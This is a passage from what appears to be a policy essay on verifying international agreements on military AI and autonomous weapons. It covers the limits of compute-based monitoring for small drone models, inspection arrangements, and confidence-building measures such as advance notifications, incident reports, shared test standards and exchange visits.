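Many weapons already use AI trained on too few chips for a satellite to find reliably. If an arms company can train vehicle-recognition software on eight chips, it needs less than a thousandth of the number a satellite can reliably find, and the finished program runs on a small computer inside a drone. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to projects that use thousands of chips over several months, and they acknowledge that small-scale AI "may often suffice" for narrow military applications.

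Fujimoto and Benz are more hopeful about limits on computing power. They suggest that computing power may be more closely related to risk in military AI than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The hypothesis seems more likely to hold for a large language model that helps plan a campaign than for a drone's recognition software. Aarne and Petrie discuss extending their chip-based guarantees to drones, but consider the idea speculative.

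An agreement on advanced models could therefore begin with data centres, while an agreement on autonomous weapons would need sealed records, registered drones and visits to military bases. The two might also need different inspectors. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues studied past arms control agreements in *Who Watches?* and found that adversaries relied disproportionately on inspectors from international institutions. For the near term, they recommend that governments oversee AI laboratories directly while states prepare an international body. Such oversight could cover a company that supplies a model for targeting software, but it wouldn't show a rival state how an army uses the software.

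### Measures short of inspection

States could adopt weaker measures now, or write them into the instrument that the CCW's expert group is due to develop by 2028. Diplomats call many of them "confidence-building measures" because they make a state's conduct easier to understand without limiting its weapons.

A government could notify others before it fields a new type of autonomous weapon or holds a large exercise with one. During the Cold War, European and North American states similarly promised 42 days' notice of large troop exercises, though Russia stopped taking part in 2023. Outsiders could compare a dated notice with the government's later conduct, and legislators could ask whether testing had finished by that date. This would give them only slight leverage, because a government can give notice and still proceed as planned.

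Incident reports could give outsiders more evidence. In September, Washington and Beijing agreed on a warning channel for serious AI incidents, which they could extend to weapons that fire in error. Once a government has admitted a fault, its officials will find it harder to tell a review panel that the system has none. If it hides the fault, its rival may not believe it when it reports a real accident in the next crisis. But governments will be reluctant to reveal weaknesses in wartime, and might pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction.

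Shared test standards probably offer the most influence, because buyers can make purchases depend on meeting them. African governments that buy AI-enabled weapons rely on suppliers' claims about how the weapons identify targets and when they hold fire, according to The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026). Experts could help write an independent test of those claims and show buyers how to read the results. But a state that builds drones only for its own forces could ignore the test without losing sales.

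Exchange visits let foreign officers and engineers watch a system in use. Visitors could time how long an operator takes to approve a target and ask what happens when the radio link fails. The host will show them its best crew under good conditions, but they may still learn whom to call after an accident. A host that cancels a visit can expect the other side to cancel the return visit.
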